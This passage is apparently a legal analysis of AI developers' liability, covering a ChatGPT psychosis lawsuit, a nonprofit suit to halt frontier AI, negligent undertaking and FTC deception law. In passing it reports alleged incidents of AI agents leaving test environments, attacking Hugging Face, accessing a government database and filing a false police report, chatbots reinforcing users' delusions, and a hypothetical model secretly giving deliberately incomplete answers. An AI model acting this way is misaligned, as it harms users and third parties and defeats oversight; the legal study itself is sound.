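In October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people, although Lines's lawyers put the figure at roughly 800,000. The estimate shows that the problem was large by then, but not that ChatGPT had caused anyone's symptoms. The lawyers also cite a test in which a later model behaved as OpenAI wanted in only 27 percent of difficult mental health conversations, and they infer that GPT-4o probably failed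 in about 73 percent of "critical mental health interactions". The inference is weak because the test covered a different model and used especially challenging conversations.

As evidence of feasibility, Lines points out that ChatGPT could already block requests for images that might violate its content policies. He also describes a conversation on October 30, 2025, in which GPT-4o told him it could not "role-play or impersonate a divine being". His lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore had the tools to protect him all along. The refusal shows that the change was possible by October, but OpenAI could reply that making it took months of research.

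A judge would have to decide how the jury could use that later change. Courts normally exclude safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. If the company denies that a precaution was feasible, a plaintiff may still use them to show that it was. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's version of the rule does not cover strict liability claims. Lines could therefore rely on the October change more freely for his product claims than for his negligence claims. Federal courts, however, also exclude such evidence as proof of a product defect.

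Lines also wants punitive damages, for which he must show that OpenAI consciously disregarded his safety. In the April post, OpenAI conceded that it "did not fully account for" how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This admission could help him prove carelessness, but it also suggests that OpenAI overlooked the danger, which would weaken his claim for punitive damages.

### Why a general warning may prove little

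A developer can argue that a warning about extinction does not show it knew its chatbot might reinforce a user's delusions, just as an airline executive who says that flying always carries some risk has not admitted knowing about a cracked wing. Under California law, the general kind of harm must have been foreseeable, but the defendant need not have foreseen the exact sequence of events. A developer's statement that lonely users might come to depend on a chatbot would help Lines much more than warnings about extinction.

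Context can also change what a statement proves. Lines's lawyers quote Altman as acknowledging that people use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". Altman was speaking in a 2025 podcast interview about privacy, and his point was that conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal confidentiality of conversations with a therapist. Evidence rules allow a party to show the jury the rest of a misleadingly shortened statement, and Altman's full remark looks much less like an admission of danger.

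Remarks by critics inside a company raise a different difficulty, because they may not be attributable to the company. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI safety team, said around the time of his resignation in 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI could object that he was no longer speaking for the company. Altman replied, "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it", and Lines could argue that Altman had adopted at least part of the criticism.

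A developer would struggle to argue that its public warnings met its legal duty to warn an individual user. An adequate warning has to reach the people at risk and describe the danger well enough for them to avoid it, and Senate testimony about bioweapons does neither for a person in a manic episode. A warning also doesn't usually excuse a dangerous design that the company could reasonably have changed. Public warnings may help a developer more under one of California's two tests for a design defect, which asks whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. If it is widely known that chatbots make mistakes, consumers may expect less of them.

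There is also the policy objection that if every warning can be used as evidence in court, company lawyers will advise executives to say less, and the public will learn less about the risks. A judge can reduce this problem by requiring the warning to closely match the injury, but cannot remove it. Silence is also risky for a company, because internal documents may later show that it knew about the danger and hid it.

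### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT had caused psychological harm to the plaintiffs or their relatives. Coordination lets one judge handle the cases' shared questions before trial. The order did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or whether OpenAI had been careless. In May, the National Law Review reported that the main legal questions had yet to be addressed, including whether Section 230 or the First Amendment protects chatbot developers from these claims.

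The closest earlier ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the developer of a chatbot app after her son's suicide. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed much of the case to continue, treating the chatbot as a product for claims about its design features. The judge was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

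Developers' descriptions of their own technology could help either side in the coordinated cases. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that generative AI is "opaque in a way that fundamentally differs from traditional software", because nobody programs each response. A plaintiff could argue that a company that does not understand its product should test it more carefully. A developer could answer that no engineer chose the harmful reply, so a better design would not have changed any particular line of code. The essay is not a party admission by OpenAI, because Amodei runs Anthropic, but an expert witness might discuss it.

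Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars a company that developed an AI system from defending itself by asserting that the system caused the harm autonomously. Lines invokes this section, but OpenAI may respond that it does not govern events in 2025 because it took effect in 2026.

### The nonprofits' suit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits used the industry's warnings to support a request for an injunction. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued companies in the Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX groups in San Francisco Superior Court under California's Unfair Competition Law. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they write that the defendants have told the public about catastrophic risks and "are not wrong".

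The nonprofits call five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Two are pursuing AI that improves itself and pursuing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community.

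The California nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would bar each developer from building or deploying any system more capable than the best one it had on the day the nonprofits sued. The second would bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI.

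The table shows the main statements the nonprofits quote, with the objections the companies are likely to raise.

| Statement | What it could help to show | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2015: superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | OpenAI's chief executive has long known of the risk | He wrote it in February 2015, before OpenAI existed |
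| Musk: developing AI is like "summoning the demon" (2014) and could lead to "civilization destruction" (2023) | The head of SpaceX takes the danger seriously | He was not speaking for a SpaceX AI business in either year |
| Amodei, 2025: about a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" | Anthropic's chief executive thinks disaster is fairly likely | The figure covers the whole world's AI, not Anthropic's next model |
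| Google DeepMind, 2025: human-level AI is plausible by 2030 and could "permanently destroy humanity" | Google's own researchers foresee severe harm | The paper also proposes ways to reduce the risk |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive: superhuman AI raises safety concerns, including keeping humanity in control | Meta has considered the problem | Raising a concern is not predicting a disaster |
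| Anthropic, November 2026: the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident | The company has considered how large the harm could be | The size of a possible loss does not show how likely it is |

Anthropic's insurance warning is the easiest of these to use, because the company made it in a formal filing with a regulator two days before the suit. The older remarks by Altman and Musk are much weaker as party admissions by their companies. Each statement also counts as an admission only against the party that made it, so the nonprofits could not use Amodei's 25 percent figure to show what Meta believed, even though Anthropic and Meta are defendants in the same case.

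A company's past advertisements and knowledge can be central to a nuisance case, as they were in a California case over lead paint. In 2017, an appeals court there largely upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting the paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. But that paint was already on the walls, and the trial judge had ordered the companies to pay for its removal, whereas the nonprofits want to prevent harm that is mostly still to come.

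#### Standing

Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The four nonprofits allege that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization has standing if it spends resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as the spending is not part of preparing the lawsuit. Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy that, according to the association, punished doctors for referring patients to providers outside its network. The court held that the association could meet this test with the 200 to 250 hours of staff time it said it had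 spent investigating the policy and helping doctors respond.

The nonprofits' position is less straightforward than that of the association, which was responding to one policy of one insurer. They are responding to an entire industry and have to link their spending to each defendant. The Alliance for Secure AI may have particular trouble, because campaigning about AI is its normal work and the companies will ask what it would otherwise have done with the money. The Irreplaceable Education Fund says it moved resources from other projects, which is closer to the facts in Aetna.

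Suing in state court helps all four. In 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in a case about the abortion drug mifepristone that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" in federal court by paying for research and advocacy against something it opposes.

#### Causation and remedy

The nonprofits' best evidence concerns past events. Their complaint opens with five incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. All five involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the nonprofits need comparable evidence against the other developers. Claims based on the predicted catastrophes are even harder to prove, because nobody can yet say which company's model would cause one, or how.

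Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control failures credible but considers the requested injunction much harder to justify. He points out that the nonprofits tend to treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it. Doctors safely prescribe some medicines whose workings scientists only partly understand. But regulators test medicines before sale, and the nonprofits could answer that nobody has the same power over AI models.

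The first order would also fit the past incidents badly, because it would leave in use the existing models that carried out the attacks. A judge would have to decide whether a new model that was better at chemistry but worse at programming was "more capable". The order would not stop developers outside the case. California judges may also decline to rule on Unfair Competition Law claims that would require them to make complex policy or supervise an industry as a regulator would. The second order is narrower, but the judge would still have to say how much human direction stops research from being autonomous.

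*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that after Florida asked a judge in September to restrict OpenAI's development of new models, a company spokesperson said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until they had additional safeguards. This helps the nonprofits argue for their remedy because it makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that a pause is impossible. But a pause that a company chooses and can end is very different from one that a judge imposes on five competitors.

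Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. Bot Mutiny reported that no defendant had filed a reply in court by November 13. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so the companies did not have to answer before mid-December. Bot Mutiny also noted a separate suit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, although the nonprofits say some of these same companies will not slow down.

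### The tobacco companies' denials

People who want to hold AI developers responsible often compare them to tobacco companies, but those companies made almost the opposite kind of statement. In January 1954, several of them published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers. They said they believed their products were not harmful and promised to support research into smoking and health. For decades afterwards, the industry publicly disputed that smoking caused disease or was addictive.

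The federal government sued the major tobacco companies in 1999. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), after a trial of about nine months, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had known smoking was harmful and conspired to deceive the public. The evidence included internal documents in which their scientists and executives acknowledged what the companies were denying. Kessler held the companies liable for racketeering and ordered them to publish corrective statements and stop using terms such as "light" and "low tar". The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld most of her decision in 2009.

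An AI developer that warns of extinction has not concealed the risk of extinction, so a fraud claim like the one against Philip Morris would fail on that point. The warning still helps a plaintiff, because the developer can no longer say that it did not know of the risk. The government needed years of litigation and millions of pages of documents to establish what the tobacco companies knew, whereas Anthropic has stated its view of catastrophic risk in its share filing.

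A developer that speaks openly about superintelligence could still follow the tobacco pattern by hiding test results showing that its current chatbot harms some users. Lines alleges something similar. He claims that OpenAI marketed GPT-4o as safe after compressing its safety testing into one week, compared with more than six months for GPT-4. If internal documents support him, OpenAI's candor about distant risks will be a weak defense.

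The Frank Statement also raised the question of whether a public promise to protect people can create a legal duty to do it properly. Minnesota sued the tobacco industry in 1994, claiming that the companies had taken on a special duty by publishing the statement. The case settled in 1998 before the jury reached a verdict.

### When a voluntary safeguard creates a duty

American law generally does not require people to protect strangers from dangers they did not create. Negligent undertaking, the claim Section 230 blocked in Cecilia Barnes's case, is an exception under which people who choose to help can be liable if they do so carelessly. Most courts follow two sections of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law of civil wrongs.

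Section 323 applies when a company undertakes to protect someone directly. The company is liable for physical harm if its carelessness increased the risk, or if the person was harmed because he relied on the company's help. Section 324A applies when the company provides a service to one person that it should recognize as necessary to protect another. It allows liability on the same two grounds, and also when the company took over a duty that its client already owed to the injured person. Neither section covers purely financial losses.

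A 2018 California case, *O'Malley v. Hospitality Staffing Solutions*, shows that doing a small favor can create a legal duty. A man who could not reach his wife at her hotel asked the staff to check on her. A maintenance worker went to the room and reported that nobody was there. She was lying on the floor with a brain aneurysm, and her husband found her hours later. The appeals court let the couple's claim go to trial. If the hotel had refused to check, her husband might have gone sooner or called someone else.

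The increased-risk test is hard to meet. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a motorcyclist was hurt at a dangerous intersection where property developers had agreed to install traffic signals but had not yet done so. The California Supreme Court ruled against him because the delay had not made the intersection more dangerous than it already was. By that reasoning, a chatbot developer that adds a suicide alert is not liable merely because the alert fails, if the user is no worse off than without it. This protects companies that try to help, but it also means that a badly built safeguard may create no liability.

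Reliance can change the result. Suppose a developer sells a chatbot to a school district and undertakes to notify counselors whenever a student writes about self-harm. The district therefore cancels its own monitoring service. The developer carelessly lets the alerts stop working, and a student is hurt after weeks of messages that nobody saw. Under section 324A, the student could base a claim on the district's reliance, even without having heard of the developer's promise.

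A public pledge is a weaker basis for a duty. The American Law Institute left open whether a promise counts as an undertaking if the company never starts to carry it out. A developer that tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons has at least started, and victims of an attack could argue that it tested carelessly. They would still have to show that the testing made them less safe, perhaps because a government agency relied on the results and did no tests of its own. The duty would also cover only the task the developer took on, so testing for biological weapons would not make it responsible for failing to test for cyberattacks.

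Lines brings his negligent undertaking claim only against Altman personally, which is unusual. He alleges that OpenAI owed its users a duty to make GPT-4o safe and had given the work to specialist teams. Altman then allegedly took over and cut the testing to a few days so that OpenAI could launch one day before Google announced a competing model. Because Lines relies on increased risk and on the rule about taking over another's duty, he does not need to show that he knew what Altman was doing. His argument about risk is stronger than the motorcyclist's in Paz, since he claims that users would have been safer if Altman had left the safety teams alone.

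Altman can reply that setting a launch date is part of a chief executive's ordinary job rather than an extra responsibility he volunteered for. Lines's complaint helps him somewhat by alleging in one paragraph that he directed OpenAI's safety policies as chief executive, and in another that nobody expected him to be mainly responsible for the safety work. The claim also refers to "Sam's death", although Lines survived and his first name is Michael, so Lines's lawyers may have adapted it from another case. They can easily correct that error, but they will still need evidence of what Altman took over and of what the safety teams would have found with more time.

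## Deception under the US Federal Trade Commission Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it against most American businesses. The FTC can act against deceptive safety claims without proving that a product injured someone, as Michael Lines must do with ChatGPT, or that someone relied on a promise, as a customer who invokes promissory estoppel must do.

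### The 1983 test for deception

The agency explained how it identifies deception in a 1983 policy statement, and courts have largely adopted its test. The FTC must show three things:

1. The company made a statement, left something out or engaged in a practice that was likely to mislead consumers.
2. It was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company was addressing a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would have understood it.
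3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect consumers' decisions about the product.

A true statement can be deceptive because of what it implies. Kraft truthfully advertised that it made each of its cheese slices from five ounces of milk, but processing removed about 30 percent of the calcium. The FTC found that the advertisements implied that a slice had as much calcium as the milk, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding in 1992. Similarly, a developer that says "outside experts test every model" may imply that the experts had enough time and access to find serious problems.

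Sayyed explains that if an implied claim is not reasonably clear from the advertisement itself, the FTC needs other evidence of how consumers understood it, such as a survey. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, along with claims about central matters such as safety and performance. It has promised to take "special caution" with other implied claims.

### Evidence before the claim

Under the substantiation rule, a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Consumers assume the company has one, so a company without one has misled them even if the claim later turns out to be true. How much evidence the company needs depends on the product, the cost of getting the evidence, the consequences of a false claim and what experts in the field consider adequate. If the company mentions a particular kind of evidence, as in "independent tests show", it must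 have at least that evidence.

The FTC applied this rule to Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-generated text as 98 percent accurate. The agency alleged that independent testing on general text had found an accuracy of 53 percent. According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), Workado claimed to have developed the tool with a broad range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the model was trained mainly to classify academic writing.

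A developer that advertises "our model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon" would need strong evidence, which it might struggle to get, because the consequences could be terrible if the claim were wrong. "Our model refused 98 percent of the requests in our weapons test" would be much easier to support.

### Intent, reliance and injury

The FTC must show that a claim was material and likely to mislead. It does not have to prove intent, so a developer that sincerely believed in a defective safeguard can still have deceived its customers. Nor does it have to find a particular consumer whom the claim fooled, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) acknowledged in comments to the FTC. It also does not have to prove an actual loss, because a material claim is by definition one that could change what people choose.

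The main difference between Section 5 and equitable or promissory estoppel is that Section 5 protects consumers in general, while estoppel protects a person who relied on a statement. The usual remedy under Section 5 is an order to stop the deceptive practice, so the FTC can act before anyone is hurt. This makes Section 5 better suited than estoppel to public safety pledges.

The families who sued Yolo lost partly because they could not justifiably treat its threats to bullies as promises to victims. The FTC did not face that obstacle when it challenged NGL Labs, the maker of another anonymous messaging app, over claims about its AI content moderation. According to an FTC staff post, the agency stopped those claims and banned the company from offering such apps to anyone under 18.

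To call a practice unfair instead of deceptive, the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it.

### Snapchat, Facebook and broken promises

Much of the law on corporate promises comes from privacy cases. In 2014, the FTC accused Snapchat of deceiving users by telling them that their photos and videos would "disappear forever" a few seconds after being opened. Recipients could keep the messages in several ways, such as by opening them in another company's app, and a security researcher had warned Snapchat about this. The company settled and agreed to 20 years of outside privacy monitoring, but paid nothing. Although Snapchat was describing what would happen to a message in the future, the FTC could treat the claim as a false description of how the app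 already worked.

In the Facebook cases, the FTC alleged that the company had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly let others see it. In December 2009, for instance, Facebook changed its site so that some information users had chosen to hide, such as their friend lists, became public. The FTC called this unfair as well as deceptive, because Facebook had applied new rules to information it had collected under the old ones. By that reasoning, a developer that promised to delete users' conversations after 30 days would take a legal risk by keeping the conversations it already held for longer. Weakening a safety framework for future models would be harder to challenge on this ground.

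Facebook also settled without paying any money. Under an order that became final in 2012, it could not misrepresent its privacy practices and had to get users' express consent before overriding their settings.

In 2019, the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated an existing FTC order. One allegation concerned Facebook's April 2014 announcement that apps would no longer be able to collect data about their users' friends. Facebook had separately told developers that existing apps could continue for another year, and the FTC alleged that some of this sharing lasted until at least June 2018. Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty, which the FTC could seek only because the order was already in place. A company that pays nothing in a first settlement can therefore face a large penalty if it later breaks another promise.

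### Evolv's weapons scanners

The FTC's case against Evolv Technologies is the closest so far to a case about AI safety claims. Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use sensors and AI to look for weapons, and schools are among its main customers. According to the FTC's November 2024 complaint, Evolv claimed that its Express scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless personal items, so visitors would not have to empty their pockets or bags. The company also claimed that the scanners were more accurate than metal detectors, screened people faster and reduced labor costs.

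The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools while raising alarms over laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, a student brought a seven-inch knife through a scanner and stabbed another student with it. Officials then made the system more sensitive, and the FTC alleged that the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent.

Evolv settled when the FTC sued. It agreed not to misrepresent its test results, how well its products detect weapons and ignore harmless items, or how they compare with metal detectors. It also had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The settlement included no payment, and no judge decided whether the allegations were true.

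Chatbot safeguards involve a similar trade-off, because a filter that blocks more dangerous requests usually also refuses more harmless ones. A developer that advertises both strong protection and few needless refusals should therefore have test results for both at the same filter setting. If it measured protection with a strict filter and refusals with a loose one, the advertisement could mislead even if both figures were correct.

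### Whether the FTC could enforce the White House commitments

Seven AI companies announced their commitments at the White House in July 2023. Four days later, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) that the FTC could enforce them, because the agency can act against companies that break promises to consumers, including promises to follow voluntary principles. The argument works only if the commitments pass several tests.

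Kelley Drye pointed out that senior officials of each company affirmed the commitments in public and that some companies repeated them on their own websites. This is a good answer to the objection that the companies made their promises to the government and not to consumers. Microsoft's version added commitments, such as following a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. A post like that, on a site where the company also sells its products, is much closer to advertising than the White House document is. A company that never used the commitments in its marketing could argue that it was taking part in a policy debate. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), objecting to a later FTC proposal in *Comments of TechFreedom*, stressed that the agency itself has recognized that its jurisdiction is limited to commercial speech.

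Some of the commitments are also too vague. In its article, Kelley Drye conceded that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" leave companies leeway, and it relied mainly on the promises to test for listed risks and to report on systems' capabilities and limitations. It also noted that the FTC considers the overall impression a claim gives to an ordinary consumer, "not to a contracts lawyer". That standard helps against a company that uses fine print to qualify its claims, but it does not make "give priority to research on societal risks" a measurable promise.

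Whether the commitments affected anyone's choice is less certain. The FTC could presume that express claims about safety matter to consumers, but a company may rebut that presumption. All seven companies had made the same eight commitments, so they gave a consumer choosing between ChatGPT and Claude no reason to prefer either. The FTC would have a stronger case involving a customer such as a hospital, which might not have bought any chatbot had it known that nobody outside the company had tested the product.

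The most difficult test is whether the statement was false when the company made it. Kelley Drye cited cases against companies that misdescribed their practices at the time by falsely claiming to comply with data-transfer programs or advertising codes. If a developer sincerely planned outside testing in July 2023, its statement was not false merely because it later dropped the plan. The FTC would have to show that the developer never meant to do the testing, or that it kept advertising the commitment after abandoning it. Facebook's announcement about apps was more vulnerable because the company had told developers and users different things.

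The FTC's best case would therefore be against a developer that skipped outside testing of its latest major model while its website still promised such testing for every major model. To prove it, the FTC could demand internal records, a power Wang and colleagues did not have when they scored the companies.

Kelley Drye's article predicted that the FTC "probably will" enforce the commitments, but none of the cases in DiResta's August 2026 survey concerns them. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) has since made the same argument about new commitments, which leading developers signed at the White House in September 2026 and which would be subject to the same tests.

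### The 2026 proposal on undisclosed steering

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a much broader use of its deception power. Its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concerns companies that secretly steer what their AI systems produce. President Trump had ordered the agency to write such a statement the previous December. The commissioners voted 2-0 to seek public comment on the draft (FTC, 2026).

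The FTC reads AI companies' marketing as a claim that their systems aim for the best possible output. It therefore argues that a company may deceive consumers if it secretly trains its system to pursue another objective, such as "equity".

Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, lists other examples from the draft, including changes a company makes under political pressure or to avoid liability under state law. Ordinary mistakes generally do not count, but a company could still deceive people by misstating how often its system makes them. Companies can avoid liability by disclosing the other objective prominently enough to change what users expect.

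Several commenters questioned the evidence. The draft supported its view of consumers mainly by saying that they accept AI answers unchecked more than 90 percent of the time. Sayyed replied that this may show that people rely on the answers, but it does not show what they believe about how companies train the systems. He also pointed out that the FTC's evidence of secret steering was a single news report about an employee's remarks.

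Others thought the standard itself made no sense. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argued that a company cannot make a useful chatbot without deciding how it should behave, so there is no neutral version to measure distortion against. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the consumer group NCLC objected to the assumption that correcting bias makes a system less accurate.

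The constitutional objection was that the FTC would have to judge the content of speech. Szóka and colleagues wrote that the agency "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity." They recalled that in 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to act on a complaint about Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he could not evaluate the slogan without evaluating the news.

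This objection is strong when the dispute is about a chatbot's answers on politics, but much weaker when it is about a developer's claim that outside experts test its models. The FTC can check that claim without judging anything the chatbot has written. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accepted that the agency keeps ample authority over AI companies' "data practices, security representations, billing, and marketing claims".

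The draft also asserts that federal law overrides state laws, including Colorado's AI law, that require companies to steer outputs in ways the FTC considers deceptive. Sayyed replied that a company could comply with both by following the state law and disclosing that it had done so.

The comment period closed on July 31. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the document as a proposed statement with no effective date. Even a final version would not be binding law, so the FTC would still have to prove each case under section 5.

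### Safeguards that users do not know about

The FTC's theory could also apply to safety measures. Suppose a developer's system flags a biology question as risky and, instead of refusing, gives a deliberately incomplete answer that appears to be its best attempt. A vaccine researcher who pays for the service wastes two weeks on that answer. She reasonably assumed the system was trying to help, and she would have used another tool if she had known otherwise. The developer's good motive is irrelevant to whether the answer was deceptive.

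The draft makes exceptions for limits imposed for cybersecurity and for refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. The biology safeguard might not fit either exception. Sayyed thought the exceptions had no basis in the law of deception, since an undisclosed safety refusal frustrates a user's objective just as an undisclosed political aim does. He thought that whether either is deceptive should depend on evidence of what consumers expect.

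An open refusal is much less likely to mislead, because the user learns immediately that the system will not help, and can look elsewhere. It could still raise the question of whether the sale was deceptive if the developer had advertised unrestricted help with biology and then blocked most of it.

A developer could reduce the risk with a prominent notice that its models may withhold or shorten answers about dangerous biology. It would not have to publish the exact triggers, which would help people evade them. But the notice must not exaggerate, for example by claiming that the system blocks every dangerous request when it misses a third of them.

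### Remedies and priorities

Only the FTC can enforce section 5 of the FTC Act. Consumers and competitors who want to sue over a misleading safety claim must use other laws, such as state consumer statutes.

The agency also has limited power to get money back for consumers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), lower courts had ordered a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion for misleading borrowers about the cost of its loans. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that section 13(b), which the FTC had long used to seek refunds directly in federal court, allows injunctions but not monetary awards.

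The FTC can still recover money for customers under section 19, but the process is slower. It must first win an order in its own administrative proceedings, then persuade a judge that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A developer that made an honest mistake about its safeguards could therefore have to correct its advertising but owe its customers nothing. The FTC can recover money more easily when a company breaks a specific FTC rule, such as one on telemarketing, but it has no such rule on AI safety claims.

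The FTC's priorities change with its leadership. In the post that described the NGL case, FTC staff called speculation about human extinction "well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns". In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the agency to review investigations and orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. It concluded that the possibility of misuse by customers did not show that Rytr had broken the law.

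Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, dissented from the original Rytr order but has not opposed every AI case. The law firm WSGR summarized his past statements, including one on Evolv, as warning against aggressive regulation of AI while supporting action against companies that make deceptive claims about AI.

### Recent cases and the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC's recent AI cases fit that description. The table uses DiResta's account of them.

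| Company | What the FTC alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A media conglomerate, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works | They advertised an AI service that used conversations captured by consumers' devices to target advertisements, but actually resold email lists | Proposed orders: $880,000 from the conglomerate and $25,000 from each of the others |
| FBA Machine | It falsely guaranteed income from online stores run with AI software | Proposed $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended, and a ban on selling business opportunities |
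| Air AI | It made unsupported claims about earnings and its products' performance, and misrepresented its refund guarantees | Proposed $18 million judgment and a ban on selling business opportunities |

All three cases concern what buyers would get for their money, not whether a powerful model was safe to release. They also add little to the case law. TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026) found thirteen AI consumer protection cases on the FTC's website in March 2026, apparently none of which had ended in a decision on the merits. Evolv, for example, accepted limits on its claims without challenging the FTC's theory in court.

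The FTC's investigation of frontier developers may provide a larger test. On September 30, 2026, the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). The news came a day after technology leaders signed the White House accord (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan wrote that the inquiry reportedly covers safety controls on AI agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents left their test environments, such as the Hugging Face attack.

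Ferguson had signaled the agency's interest a few days earlier, at a Reuters event on September 25. He said existing law should be tried before Congress writes new rules, and he rejected the idea that a company can blame its AI agent for what the agent does. But an agent's attack on another company's computers is not itself a deceptive statement, so to bring a deception case, the FTC would need to identify a claim about safeguards that the incident showed to be false or unsupported. Otherwise, it would have to prove that the company's conduct was unfair, which requires substantial injury.

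The agency also planned to seek information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the agency was expected to send its demands within weeks. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents before it files a case, whereas a private plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before obtaining them. The FTC could therefore compare a developer's public claims with its internal test results before deciding whether to sue.

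## State lawsuits over AI safety claims

Every American state has a consumer protection law, and many closely follow section 5 of the FTC Act. Florida's statute, for example, requires judges to give great weight to how the FTC and the federal courts interpret section 5. A state attorney general who challenges a misleading safety claim can therefore often use the federal test for deception, which doesn't require proof that anyone believed the claim.

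The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but a state can seek a penalty for each violation in its first lawsuit. The maximum per violation is $2,500 in California and $10,000 in Texas. Florida also allows up to $10,000, but only for willful violations.

State attorneys general often hire private law firms for large cases, so a small state can bring a case that its own staff could not handle. The firm representing Kentucky in its suit against a chatbot company helped lead the litigation over opioids and social media addiction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

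### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes the statute's wording as "broad, sweeping".

- **Unlawful** practices are those that break some other law. A developer that violated a data security statute, for instance, could also be liable under the Unfair Competition Law, even if the data security statute had no penalties of its own.
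- **Unfair** practices can be legal under every other statute. Courts disagree about the test in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness, some require a link to a policy that the legislature has adopted, and some borrow the FTC's test for unfairness.
- **Fraudulent** practices are those likely to deceive members of the public. The word is misleading, because the state does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

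Private plaintiffs have to prove more than the state does. A private plaintiff who alleges deception must show that she lost money or property and, generally, that she relied on the company's statement. Suppose a developer advertises that its staff watch every safety test around the clock, when nobody watches at night. The attorney general could sue as soon as he learned of it, but a subscriber would have to show that she saw the advertisement and would otherwise have paid less or nothing.

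A private plaintiff who won could recover only restitution, meaning money the developer had obtained from her. A company whose computers were damaged during an unwatched test would get little from this law, since the money it spent on repairs never went to the developer. To recover that money, the company would have to sue for negligence or under a computer crime statute. Only public officials can collect civil penalties. A 2023 statute also lets California's attorney general seek the profits a company made from a violation.

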